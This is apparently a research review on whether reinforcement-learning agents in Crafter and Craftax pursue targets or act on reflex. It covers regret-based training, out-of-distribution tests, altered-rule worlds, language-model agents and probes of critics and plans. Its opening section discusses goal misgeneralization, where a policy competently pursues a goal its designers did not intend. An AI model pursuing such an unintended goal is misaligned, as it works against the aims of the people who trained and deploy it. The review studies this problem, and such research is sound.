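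Ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when distinguishing levels are rare. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share α of levels is distinguishing, and training stops within ε of the best possible average return. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy.

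Minimax regret training is instead designed to find the policy with the lowest worst-case regret over all mixes of levels. If a policy can see the whole level, zero regret is possible in principle on every level, so a policy within ε of the optimum has at most ε regret on any mix, including one made entirely of distinguishing levels. Crafter agents see only a small part of the map, so some regret is unavoidable and the guarantee is looser.

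Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. They compared ordinary random sampling with robust prioritised replay and ACCEL, both described earlier. In the main comparisons, distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the generator's output. They then measured returns on 256 distinguishing levels.

| Game | Wrong goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which random sampling worked |
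|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | collect keys beyond those needed | about 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked below that. ACCEL did best when it could calculate the exact best return for each level, and it then worked in all three games even at 0.001%. When it had to estimate that return from the highest score so far, it did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. The estimates were poor because agents rarely scored high by chance in levels with few chests. Craftax would have the same problem, since its best possible returns are unknown.

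In Crafter, a world that distinguished "find coal" from "head for grey terrain" would need coal outside grey terrain, such as on grass. The normal generator never produces such a world, so training on more of its worlds can't correct an agent that has learned to head for grey terrain. In the maze games, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even if it started with no distinguishing levels, provided its edits could create them. The unrestricted swaps in the earlier Craftax comparison could presumably put ore in grassland. The agents trained with those swaps did worst of all, but they were tested only in ordinary worlds, where a better understanding of what coal is would help little.

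### Is there a direct test in Crafter?

The distinction bears on whether training by reward produces goal-directed agents by default. If it does, an agent in an unfamiliar situation may work competently towards something its designers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues argue that this could be worse than ordinary incompetence, which only causes accidents. If training mostly produces reflexes, unfamiliar situations should more often lead to confused or useless behaviour.

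No published experiment in Crafter or Craftax seems to put an agent through the diamond test and record whether it changes its route or replaces its tool. Naderi and colleagues came closest. They added and removed diamonds and iron pickaxes in recorded situations and found that the agent's estimate of future reward usually depended on both being present. But the agent was already facing the diamond, so it had no route to choose. They also measured the critic, the part of the network that estimates reward, rather than the actor, which picks the actions.

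The actor and critic can disagree. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest just before the end wall, but the actor went straight through the wall. Giving the actor the same edited situations would show whether the pickaxe changes a Crafter agent's actions as well as the critic's estimate of future reward. For evidence of pursuit, the diamond would also have to be several steps away, with something between it and the agent.

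## What happens when objects look different, change in number or follow new rules?

Trained agents usually do worse when objects change colour, when resources become scarce and enemies multiply, and when the rules change. Their scores may drop because they don't recognise an object, don't know a new rule, or know the rule but fail to use it, or because the new world is harder for any agent. Only a failure to use what they know counts directly against the idea that agents pursue targets. The experiments that come closest to isolating this failure use language models, not agents trained by reinforcement learning.

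### Unfamiliar colours

Stanić and colleagues tested changes in appearance in seven of their 15 CrafterOOD settings. Trees, cows, zombies, skeletons, stone and coal each came in four colours, the usual one and three new ones. The test worlds contained only the new colours, in equal shares. In training, the share of each new colour ranged from 25% down to zero across the settings, and the usual colour made up the rest. The recipes stayed the same.

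They trained six kinds of agent for a million steps, with ten runs per setting. These are the Crafter scores of three of them, first in the training worlds and then in the test worlds:

| Share of each new colour in training | PPO without memory | PPO with memory | Object-centric agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 9.9 → 10.0 | 11.5 → 11.4 | 9.6 → 10.6 |
| 4% | 10.1 → 9.1 | 11.5 → 10.1 | 10.5 → 9.4 |
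| 2% | 10.9 → 8.6 | 11.4 → 9.1 | 10.5 → 9.9 |
| 1% | 10.5 → 7.3 | 11.9 → 8.2 | 10.3 → 9.3 |
| None | 10.5 → 7.3 | 10.7 → 5.8 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

At 16%, none of the six agents lost more than 0.1 points. As with the misplaced coin in CoinRun, a little variety in training helped a lot, and even at 4% all six scored above 9 in the test worlds. The results for PPO without memory are identical in the last two rows, including the spread between runs, so one may be a copying error.

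When the agents had never seen the new colours, PPO without memory lost 30% of its score and PPO with memory lost 46%. Stanić and colleagues attribute the remaining success to chance and to objects that kept their colour, such as water and iron, but that can't be the whole explanation. Only five achievements require none of the recoloured objects: drinking, collecting a sapling, planting it, eating the plant and waking up. An agent that unlocked all five in every episode, and nothing else, would have a Crafter score of 1.9%, and random play in ordinary worlds scores 1.6%. The agents scored higher than both, so they must have made some use of recoloured objects. Perhaps some of the new colours were close enough to the old ones for the agents to recognise the objects. Or an agent may have chopped a recoloured tree by accident and could then use the wood to craft as usual.

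These failures mostly suggest a problem with perception. An agent that used Craftax's symbolic observation would receive the same code for a tree whatever its colour, so recolouring trees wouldn't affect it.

A more flexible agent could hit an unfamiliar object, notice that it got wood, and treat similar objects as trees for the rest of the episode. That requires memory, but the two agents with memory scored lowest when the colours were completely new. They had not practised learning new colours within an episode during training.

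### How the object-centric agent works

An ordinary PPO network turns the image into a grid of visual features, then combines the whole grid in a layer that has separate weights for each position. It may therefore have to learn what a cow means partly afresh for each part of the view. The object-centric agent in the table processes the image in pieces:

1. A convolutional network extracts visual features without shrinking the image.
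2. The agent cuts the result into 64 patches of 8 by 8 pixels, each slightly larger than one cell of the game, and adds information about where each patch is.
3. From each patch *i*, the network computes a key k_i, which it uses for matching, and a value v_i, which carries the patch's content. It uses the same weights for every patch.
4. An extra vector, which the agent learns in training and which does not depend on the image, supplies a query *q*. The network compares the query with every key and gives each patch a weight a_i.
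5. The network adds up the values in proportion to these weights, and the policy chooses an action from the result.

The formulas for the last two steps are

a_i = exp(q·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j/√d)

output = Σ a_i v_i

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights add up to 1, so a patch that matches the query well takes weight away from the others. This is called attention. The agent has two attention layers, so patches can also exchange information with each other before the final output.

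Stanić and colleagues expected a network that represents separate objects and their positions to transfer better to new situations. Their results only partly support this. With 1% of each new colour in training, the object-centric agent lost 1.0 points in the test worlds, while PPO without memory lost 3.2. With no new colours in training, the losses were nearly equal, at 3.1 and 3.2. The design apparently helped the agent learn from rare examples but did little to help it recognise colours it had never seen. With no new colours in training, the object-centric agent scored 0.7 points higher than PPO in the test worlds, but this difference is smaller than the standard deviation across its own runs (1.2).

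Every object in Crafter is the same size, so the agent's designers could also help it by choosing patches that fit. They built another object-centric agent, in which several learned vectors each attend to the image, and tested it with patches and with single pixels. In ordinary Crafter, it scored 10.0 with patches and 6.9 with single pixels, when it had to learn which pixels belong together.

The attention weights show which parts of the image affect a decision most. In the example episodes, the agent gave high weight to a nearby tree and then to the new wood in its inventory. During a fight at night, the weight on a zombie grew as the zombie came closer. The weights make the agent easier to interpret, but they don't show whether it has a target, because an agent that chops nearby trees by reflex would rely on the same parts of the image as one pursuing wood.

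### Fewer trees and more zombies

The other eight CrafterOOD settings change the numbers of trees, coal deposits, cows, zombies and skeletons. "Easy (x4)" worlds have about four times the usual resources and about a quarter of the usual enemies, and "hard (x4)" worlds have roughly the reverse. On average, a default world has 189 trees and 15 zombies, an easy (x4) world has 764 trees and 3 zombies, and a hard (x4) world has 52 trees and 60 zombies. "Mix (x4)" worlds have four times as much of everything.

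PPO without memory scored 14.6 in the easy (x4) worlds where it trained and 3.0 in hard (x4) worlds. The object-centric agent's score fell from 17.8 to 4.9. Part of each drop comes from difficulty, since hard worlds would lower any agent's score. Stanić and colleagues didn't train any agents in hard worlds, so we don't know what score an agent trained there could reach after a million steps.

A fairer comparison keeps the test worlds the same and varies only the training worlds. These are the Crafter scores in default worlds:

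| Training worlds | PPO without memory | Object-centric agent |
|---|---|---|
| Default | about 10.3 | about 11.3 |
| Easy (x2) | 10.4 | 13.0 |
| Easy (x4) | 8.8 | 12.8 |
| Mix (x4) | 9.2 | 10.6 |

In this experiment, PPO trained in easy (x4) worlds scored 13.1 in those worlds but 8.8 in default worlds, a loss of 4.3 points. An agent trained in default worlds scores only 10.3 there, so about 2.8 points of the loss reflect the greater difficulty of default worlds, and about 1.5 reflect training in easy worlds instead of default ones.

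The object-centric agent dropped further, from 18.6 to 12.8, but it did better in default worlds after training in easy worlds than after training in default ones. With plentiful resources, it probably got further along the chain of achievements and learned things that still helped when resources were scarcer. Comparing only the size of the drops would wrongly suggest that this agent transferred worse.

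Agents trained in default worlds also fell short in easy ones, where difficulty can't be the reason. PPO without memory scored 11.3 in easy (x4) worlds after default training, but 13.1 and 14.6 in two experiments where it trained there. The default-trained agent had presumably had less practice with the later achievements. (The difference between 13.1 and 14.6, for the same agent and the same type of world, also shows how noisy these results are.)

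Changing the number of objects could in principle test whether agents pursue targets. The agent sees 63 of the map's 4,096 cells at a time, so if trees were spread evenly, it would see about 12 of them in an easy (x4) world, 3 in a default world and fewer than one in a hard (x4) world. An agent trained in an easy world can manage with a reflex to walk to the nearest visible tree. In a hard world, it often has to keep looking for something that isn't in view. But the hard worlds also have four times as many zombies as the default ones, and the published results are overall scores, so we can't tell whether the agents failed to search or died while searching. To find out, researchers could reduce only the number of trees and measure how long an agent takes to find its first wood.

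### The same objects under new rules

Tang and colleagues designed Mars to test whether agents can work out new rules by playing. It keeps Crafter's objects and its 22 achievements but changes how the world works in up to three ways:

- Terrain: where materials occur and what happens when the agent walks on them. Coal may lie in grassland, and lava may be harmless.
- Survival: what creatures and drinks do. Cows may shoot arrows, and zombies may be edible.
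- Task dependencies: what each material yields, which tool it requires, and what a table or furnace costs. Mining stone may give diamonds, and placing a table may use up two of them.

A program checks that each altered world is playable. It rejects worlds with deadlocks, such as needing a wooden pickaxe to collect the first wood, and makes sure there are enough materials for every achievement. For their experiments, Tang and colleagues chose seven altered worlds: one for each type of change, one for each pair of changes and one with all three. Skilled Crafter players reached returns of 16 to 18 in these worlds after five episodes of practice.

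In one test, the DreamerV3 agent trained for a million steps in each altered world before playing there. In the other, it trained in ordinary Crafter and then played in the altered worlds without further training.

They also tested agents based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which received a text description of the view and the inventory. With a method called ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. With induction from reflection (IfR), it also looks back after each subgoal, writes down rules that might explain what happened, and stores them for later. The IfR agent had five episodes in which to learn. These are the average returns:

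| World | DreamerV3 trained in that world | DreamerV3 trained in ordinary Crafter | GPT-4 with ReAct | GPT-4 with IfR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Terrain | 9.3 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Survival | 8.6 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Task dependencies | 8.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Terrain and survival | 7.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Terrain and tasks | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 6.9 |
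| Survival and tasks | 9.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| All three | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Over the seven altered worlds, DreamerV3 averaged 7.9 when it trained in each and 3.6 when it had trained only in ordinary Crafter. Slightly less than half of its total drop of about 8 points remained even after a million steps of training in the new world, and the rest came from not having trained there. Because there was only one world of each kind, the differences between rows in the table may depend on that world's particular rules.

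Tang and colleagues also trained PPO with default settings, but its return in ordinary Crafter was 1.9, slightly below the 2.1 that Hafner measured for random play. Its low returns in the altered worlds therefore can't be used to judge transfer.

When the rules change, DreamerV3's main problem is that it hasn't learned the new ones. In a world where diamonds can be collected by hand, an agent seeking one would waste time making an iron pickaxe if it had learned that the tool was required. DreamerV3 has a memory, so it could use a surprising result to change its behavior for the rest of the episode. But the rules never changed during its training, so it had no incentive to learn to do this.

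Learning the usual rules can even hurt an agent when those rules change. Naderi and colleagues found that their agent's critic, in 87.7% of the situations they tested, gave the highest value to the version with both iron in view and a stone pickaxe in the inventory. That ranking is correct in ordinary Crafter but may be wrong in a Mars world where collecting iron requires a different tool.

The terrain changes could have been more revealing, because Mars can put coal in grassland, which would help show whether an agent looks for coal or just heads for grey terrain. But these changes can also affect which ground is safe or passable, and Tang and colleagues reported only total results for DreamerV3, so we don't know whether it ignored coal in the grass, walked past it towards the mountains, or died on ground that used to be harmless.

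### When knowing Minecraft gets in the way

Language models learn from text that includes a lot about Minecraft. GPT-4 correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about Crafter's rules. With ReAct, it reached a return of 7.7 in ordinary Crafter without practicing there first.

In a Mars world, some of Crafter's ordinary rules are false. When Tang and colleagues added a description of the ordinary rules to GPT-4's instructions, its return barely changed in ordinary Crafter, from 7.7 to 7.9. In worlds with altered task dependencies, its return fell from 5.0 to 1.8 when the description was added. The instructions already included a warning that some mechanics differed from Minecraft's, but they didn't list the differences.

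A model's false assumptions can keep it from discovering a world's actual rules. In one world, mining a diamond by hand gives coal, but the model didn't try this because it assumed it needed an iron pickaxe. When it accidentally mined a diamond and got coal, it still recorded that interacting with a diamond block collects a diamond. After five episodes, at most 68% of the rules IfR had written down were correct, and they covered at most 28% of the true rules.

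The agent with a library of successful plans made a similar mistake. It planned to mine a tree and then place a table, and on the way it happened to get wood from grass. Because the task succeeded, the plan went into the library with the tree-mining step still in it, and the agent went on to reuse it even though it didn't work.

Tang and colleagues gave the ReAct agent a world's true rules to test whether it lacked knowledge or used it poorly. In the world with altered survival and task rules, its return rose from 1.5 to 4.9, so missing knowledge was much of the problem. In ordinary Crafter, the agent reached 7.9 when given the rules. The remaining difference could mean that the model uses unfamiliar rules badly or that the altered world is harder.

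In one example, the model stated a rule correctly but didn't use it in its plan. The agent's target was a wooden pickaxe, which required a table, and a table required two diamonds. After a failed attempt, the model correctly stated that it needed diamonds, but its new plan began with mining grass for more wood. This is closer to a failure of target pursuit than anything in the DreamerV3 results, but the researchers chose it to illustrate failure, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

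### Turning experience into rules that work

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) makes it harder for a language model to rely on its prior assumptions. Before the agent acts, a language model predicts whether the action will succeed. The system compares these predictions with what happened, prompts a language model for rules that fit the experience, and turns the rules into short Python functions. It keeps the functions that correct the most errors. These functions then override the language model's predictions, and if they predict that an action will fail, the agent looks for an alternative. The system also records what each product requires and where the agent has seen things.

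WALL-E 2.0 averaged a return of 6.7 in the seven altered worlds, compared with 5.5 for IfR. DreamerV3 averaged 7.9, but it had a million steps of practice in each world, while WALL-E 2.0 had 5,600. An altered world isn't necessarily harder, since WALL-E 2.0 scored 13.8 in the survival world, its best result, and 9.5 in ordinary Crafter. It scored 6.4 with altered task dependencies and 1.3 when everything changed.

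The learned rules eventually corrected 92.3% of a set of predictions that the language model had got wrong. They also helped the agent a lot, giving it a return of 6.7, compared with an average of 3.8 for the same kind of agent without them. But the agent still fell far short of the 16 to 18 that people reached. This may be partly because the system predicts only whether an action succeeds. In a world where stone yields diamonds, mining stone succeeds but gives the agent something the system didn't predict. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their rules are too narrow to describe several changes at once.

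*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates what an object is from what it does. In ordinary Crafter, its agent learns general roles instead of facts about particular objects, such as that trees give wood. One role is a source, which gives a certain material if the player has a certain tool. In an altered world, the agent only has to work out which objects have which roles and fill in details such as the tool and the material. It keeps several guesses about each object, raises the probability of those that fit each new result, and can deliberately test a guess when the answer would affect its next decision.

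They tested several versions with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps. These are the average returns:

| Version | Task dependencies only | Average of the seven altered worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Roles from ordinary Crafter, with no updates | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| Updates details but not roles | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Full method | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Same knowledge system, but a hand-designed planner chooses actions | 8.3 | 12.2 |

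When only the task dependencies changed, the agent did badly unless it could revise each object's role, rather than just fill in new details. Across the seven worlds, revising roles mattered less, and even roles copied from ordinary Crafter were a good starting point.

The last two rows are the most relevant to target pursuit. Letting the planner choose instead of the language model nearly doubled the average return. In the world with altered survival and task rules, the return rose from 4.3 to 15.8, almost matching that of the skilled human players. This suggests that the language model often had useful knowledge but failed to turn it into a good sequence of actions.

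The comparison isn't perfect, because an agent that makes better choices also sees more of the world and learns more about it. The planner's designers could also build in their own understanding of the game. Even so, missing knowledge can't explain why the same knowledge system was so much more useful to the planner.

A newer language model did not solve the problem by itself. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, averaged 3.0 in the altered worlds with ReAct, compared with 4.6 for GPT-4 in the original tests, although differences in set-up may explain the gap. With the role system, Luna averaged 8.1.

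Stronger models have done better in other games with strange rules. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games with hidden rules, many of which contradict common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work does not. Players tried each game five or ten times and could use what they had learned. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 out of 100 over all its attempts, compared with 53.5 for the best human player. The human's best attempts averaged slightly higher than Claude's, at 84.3 compared with 80.1.

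These results show that current models can learn rules that contradict what they have read. But Li and colleagues also saw agents learn a rule and then plan badly with it. In a haunted inn game, an agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled them without thinking ahead and had no safe room left for a later guest. No one seems to have published Mars results for models as strong as Opus 5.5, so it is unclear how much of the planning problem such models would still have in Mars.

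## What information do trained agents act on?

Trained Crafter agents can earn most of their reward by responding to what is currently on the screen. The inventory display helps them a great deal because it shows their progress. One long-trained agent also estimates quite accurately which combinations of objects and tools are about to bring a reward. These findings don't show whether agents choose actions because those actions lead to a target. Researchers have found plans inside an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, but nobody seems to have run the same tests in Crafter or Craftax.

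### Playing without memory

Stanić and colleagues' larger PPO network has no memory, so it picks each action from the current image alone. It still unlocked 19 of the 22 achievements at least occasionally after a million steps, and 21 after 20 million. This is surprising at first, because the right action depends on what the agent has already done. For example, an agent that has just made an iron pickaxe should look for a diamond rather than more iron.

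Stanić and colleagues suggest that agents use the inventory display as a "scratchpad". The display holds a lot of information about the past. For example, an iron pickaxe shows that the agent has unlocked at least nine achievements: collecting wood, stone, coal and iron, placing a table and a furnace, and making all three pickaxes. Other achievements, such as eating a cow or defeating a zombie, can't be inferred from the inventory in this way.

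To test the idea, they trained agents for a million steps without the display. These are the Crafter scores:

| Agent | With the display | Without the display |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without memory | 10.3 | 6.9 |
| PPO with recurrent memory | 10.4 | 7.7 |

Removing the display lowered the memoryless agent's score by a third, and adding memory recovered about a quarter of that loss. The recurrent agent apparently learned to track some of what the display would have shown. When the display was visible, memory made no clear difference.

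The test doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the record of progress, because the same strip of the image also shows health, food, water and rest. As Stanić and colleagues point out, an agent that can't see the strip needs memory even to know when to drink, so some of the lost score may come from agents that died of thirst. Hiding only the tools and materials would be a cleaner test.

An agent without the inventory display still scores 6.9, far above the 1.6 for random play. It can try to make a pickaxe whenever it stands next to a table, since a failed attempt uses only one step.

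So current cues can drive much of the sequence from wood to iron. But a policy without memory could still infer a target at each step. If it sees iron beyond a lake and has a stone pickaxe in its inventory, it has enough information to choose the iron and plan a route around the water. It can't find its way back to a lake that has gone out of view or remember which caves it has already searched.

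### When memory helps

Agents without memory should have particular trouble finding diamonds. According to *SCALAR*, diamonds occur on 0.5% of stone tiles in Craftax-Classic. If placements are independent, even a 63-cell view filled entirely with stone would contain a diamond only about 27% of the time. The agent usually has to search with no diamond in sight, and without memory it may search the same area twice.

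Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, trained agents with and without memory in both games. Each agent trained for a billion steps on symbolic observations, with four training runs per design and 10,240 test episodes per run. These are the average returns:

| Agent | Craftax-Classic | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without memory | 19.2 | 26.9 |
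| PPO with recurrent memory | 19.8 | 36.7 |
| PPO with a transformer and recurrent layers | 19.2 | 43.9 |

Memory hardly mattered in Craftax-Classic but made a large difference in the full game, where agents have more to remember, such as where the ladders are and what each colour of potion does in the current episode. Memory may not explain the whole difference, because the agents also differ in network size and the third agent discounts future rewards less steeply.

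The symbolic observation in Craftax-Classic contains only the visible cells, the inventory, the agent's health, food, water and energy, the direction it faces, the light level and whether it is asleep. It does not include a map, a step counter or a list of unlocked achievements. A memoryless agent that achieves a return of 19.2 from this input must infer its progress from its surroundings and inventory.

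### Editing one feature at a time

Naderi and colleagues studied what such an agent has learned about the game. They used their memoryless agent after 10 billion training steps and took situations from the 10,000 test episodes mentioned earlier. The agent collected a diamond in about a third of those episodes, and the median episode lasted 632 steps.

They tested the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, in four steps:

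1. Take a situation from a recorded episode.
2. Make copies that differ in one or two features, such as whether a diamond is visible or whether the agent has an iron pickaxe.
3. Use the rules of the game to decide which copy should be worth most.
4. Run the critic on each copy and check whether its estimates come out in that order.

The share of situations in which the critic's values fall in the expected order measures how well it has learned the rule. Editing situations is more informative than watching ordinary play, because in ordinary play an agent with an iron pickaxe also tends to be deep in the mountains with most of its achievements done.

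The final column of this table gives the approximate result for a critic that ranked the copies at random:

| What varied | Expected result | Situations | As expected | At random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and iron pickaxe | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron and stone pickaxe | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Ripe above unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
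| Water in view, water level, health | Water adds most when both levels are low | 9,473 | 82.3% | 23% |
| Cows in view, food level, health | Cows add most when both levels are low | 9,692 | 83.2% | 23% |
| Early or late inventory | Late inventory lowers the value of both early and late scenes | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |

In the water and food tests, the critic's main weakness was its response to health. When health was low, the critic assigned water a higher value for a thirsty agent than for one with plenty of water in 98.5% of situations, and assigned food a higher value for a hungry agent than for a well-fed one in 99.8%. When the agent was thirsty or hungry, the critic assigned water or food a higher value at low health than at high health in only about 85% of situations.

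The inventory result fits the idea of a scratchpad. Each achievement brings a reward only once per episode, so an agent with many tools has less left to earn. In one episode, the critic's estimate started high, fell as the agent unlocked achievements, and was close to zero by step 300. It rose briefly when the agent found a diamond around step 610.

When stone is in view, the critic usually gives a lower value to an agent with a wooden pickaxe than to one without. Naderi and colleagues treat this as a limitation of their method for very common materials. But the lower value may be right, since an agent without the pickaxe can still earn a reward by making one. To avoid the same problem in the iron and diamond tests, the researchers left out situations in which the agent had the materials to remake the missing pickaxe. This removed 3,281 situations from the iron test, a third of the total.

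### Does the critic model the world?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, meaning it has learned how the game works as a by-product of predicting reward. They argue that a critic that had learned only correlations would value any visible diamond, even one the agent could not mine.

The diamond test's 95.6% result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A critic that added one bonus for a visible diamond and another for an iron pickaxe would always rank the copy with both highest, even if it had not learned that the diamond is useless without the pickaxe. A better test would measure whether the diamond adds more value with the pickaxe than without it. The water and food tests compare differences in this way, but the published diamond result does not.

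The inventory test partly answers this objection. Extra items generally lower the critic's estimate, but a pickaxe raises it beside a diamond, so the critic has probably learned to value the combination. It could have learned this from experience, though, because the agent regularly gets a reward after facing a diamond only when it has an iron pickaxe. As we would expect from such learning, the critic's rankings became reliable during training as the agent became successful at collecting the item.

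The diamond test also didn't require finding a route, since the agent was already facing the diamond. A researcher could test whether the agent takes routes into account by comparing how it responds to a distant diamond it can reach and to one sealed behind lava.

Even a perfect critic would not show that the agent pursues diamonds, because the agent doesn't use the critic while playing. PPO uses it only during training, to estimate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. What the critic learned may well have shaped the actor, which picks the actions, but the actor could have ended up with a simple response, such as mining any diamond in front of it.

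### Why do so many episodes end in lava?

The agent's deaths offer some evidence about the actor. More than two-thirds of its episodes ended in lava. The share was higher when the agent had collected a diamond (78.0%) than when it had not (64.2%).

Naderi and colleagues think the reward explains this. An agent with full health and no achievements left can gain a health reward only by losing health first, and discounting makes the later gain worth less than the loss. If it loses a point now and regains it 30 steps later, the total is

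−0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ −0.026

Ending the episode is worth 0, which is better. An agent still hundreds of steps from a diamond is in almost the same position, as the earlier calculation showed.

The critic's estimates are broadly consistent with this. Just before the agent entered lava, the critic predicted a net loss from continuing to play in 71.8% of cases. By then the agent was nearly always low on food, water or energy, yet its health was still full in 57.2% of cases.

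The lava deaths may instead be accidents. The agent looks for ore in the mountains, where lava also occurs, and at each step beside lava it may sample a fatal move. Agents that find diamonds may spend more time near lava. The low food, water or energy before these deaths seems to count against accidents, but Naderi and colleagues don't report how often the agent's levels are that low at other times. If its food or water usually runs low late in an episode, most accidents would happen in that condition too. Negative predictions may also be common, since the critic's estimates stay close to zero for much of the episode.

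The agent may instead be indifferent to lava. When it has almost no reward left to earn, it loses very little by dying, so training does little to teach it to avoid lava. It could then often walk into lava without seeking it out.

An agent trained with a penalty for dying stopped dying in lava. The network can therefore learn to avoid lava, so the deaths don't come from an inability to recognise it. But the penalty applied to every kind of death before the time limit, and it would also teach a careless or indifferent agent to be careful. We can't tell from this result which of the three explanations is right.

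Zabounidis and colleagues' experiments include a version of Craftax-Classic in which agents can't step into lava. The memoryless agent's return was 19.3 there and 19.2 in the normal game. It's hard to tell from these returns how much lava deaths hurt the agent, because banning lava also affects health rewards. An agent that dies in lava at full health keeps 0.9 in health rewards that it would lose by starving. If lava would otherwise have ended 69% of episodes, as it did for Naderi's agent, banning it could lower the return by up to 0.6 per episode. The agent in the restricted game may therefore have unlocked more achievements for nearly the same return. This version also blocked many useless actions, which could have helped the agent in other ways.

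Naderi and colleagues' editing method could help distinguish carelessness from the reward explanation. A researcher could place the agent beside lava, change only its food level, and measure how likely the actor is to step in. Food level should make little difference if the agent is careless. If hunger made the step much more likely, that would support the reward explanation, although the agent could still be following a trained reflex to enter lava when hungry.

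### Looking for plans inside the network

Another approach is to look for a representation of what the agent will do next. The best attempt in Crafter is the classifier described earlier, from *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, which predicted the next achievement from a PPO agent's internal activations with 44.9% accuracy. But the episodes came from an expert policy, so the classifier predicted what the expert would unlock next, which may not be what the PPO agent would have done. The experiment also didn't include a classifier that used only the raw image, so we don't know how much the agent's own processing added.

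The same work then used a new method, achievement distillation, to train a network to anticipate achievements. The method trains the network to give similar internal codes to a situation and the achievement that comes next, and to the same achievement in different episodes. It also passes the code for the most recent achievement to the policy as a simple memory. The classifier's accuracy rose to 73.6%, and the median probability it gave to the correct answer rose from 0.24 to 0.75.

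The agent's Crafter score after a million steps also rose, from 15.6 to 21.8. Predicting the next achievement accounted for 3.4 points, matching achievements across episodes for 1.3 and the memory for 1.4. The agent may have improved because it uses the anticipated achievement as a target. But learning to predict achievements may also have given the network a better description of its surroundings, which would help even an agent that acts on reflex. Telling these explanations apart would require changing the anticipated achievement inside the network and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

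*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* did this kind of experiment in Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 grid, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps, without a built-in model of the game. Its network keeps a grid of internal activations that matches the board and updates this grid three times before each move.

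The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict, from the agent's activations at each square, whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and in which direction. The classifiers did far better with the agent's activations than with the raw board. Their combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

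These routes also changed in ways that look like planning. In some examples, the agent started with a direct route that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests that the agent used the extra computation to improve its plan.

To check that the plans affected behaviour, they edited them. Each classifier has a vector *w* for each answer, such as "the agent will never step here". Adding this vector to the activations *g* at a square,

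g′ = g + w

pushes the network towards representing that answer. The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long way to push one of the boxes. The agent normally took the short way. They marked the short way as "never", and added a vector for the first step of the long one.

| Edited plan | Long way taken and level solved | Same edit with random vectors |
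|---|---|---|
| Where the agent walks | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Where it pushes the box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The agent carried out the edited plan and still solved the puzzle, which is much stronger evidence that it pursues a target than an accurate classifier alone would be.

The work also includes preliminary results for a network with no memory. Its predicted routes became more accurate across its 24 blocks of layers, up to a point, and editing them in the first block redirected the agent. A network without memory can therefore apparently form a plan within a single step, so the lack of memory in Naderi's agent doesn't rule out planning.

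We can't assume that Crafter agents do the same, because they have less need to plan far ahead and less information to plan with. A Sokoban player sees the whole board, nothing moves unless the player moves it, and a careless move often makes the puzzle unsolvable. A Crafter agent sees only a small part of its world, creatures move at random, and nearly every stage on the way to iron brings its own reward.

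Results from Mini PacMan, a maze game with moving ghosts, suggest that plans may be harder to find in such games. The researchers found little sign of the walking plan they had seen in Sokoban. They had more success when they looked only 16 steps ahead, and the predicted paths often led towards a pill or a ghost the agent could eat. They didn't report editing these paths, so we don't know whether the paths guided the agent.

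### How common situations shape responses in rare ones

An agent's behaviour in an unusual situation also depends on what it learned in ordinary ones. Zabounidis and colleagues showed this in the full Craftax game with the "descend" action, which takes the agent down a floor when it is on a staircase and does nothing elsewhere.

The network gives each action *a* a score in each situation *s*,

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

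where φ(s) is the network's internal description of the situation and w_a is a set of weights for that action. A higher score means a higher probability. Early in training, the agent tries "descend" in places where it does nothing, and training lowers the action's weights. But the same weights apply on a staircase. If the network describes staircases and ordinary ground in similar ways, the action becomes less likely on staircases too, before the agent has ever learned what it does there.

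Zabounidis and colleagues proved a bound on this effect for networks with fixed descriptions. If the agent starts with *n* equally likely actions, the probability that it chooses the action the first time the action is useful is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total reduction in the action's score so far. This bound falls exponentially as small reductions add up.

They measured a similar fall in Craftax. The agent's probability of descending when it stood on a staircase started at 1/43, or about 2.3%, and dropped below 0.01% within 50 million steps. At that rate, the agent would have to stand there for more than 10,000 steps on average before trying the action. The probability stayed below 1% for over 100 million steps and recovered only once the agent had visited staircases often enough to learn that descending increases its reward.

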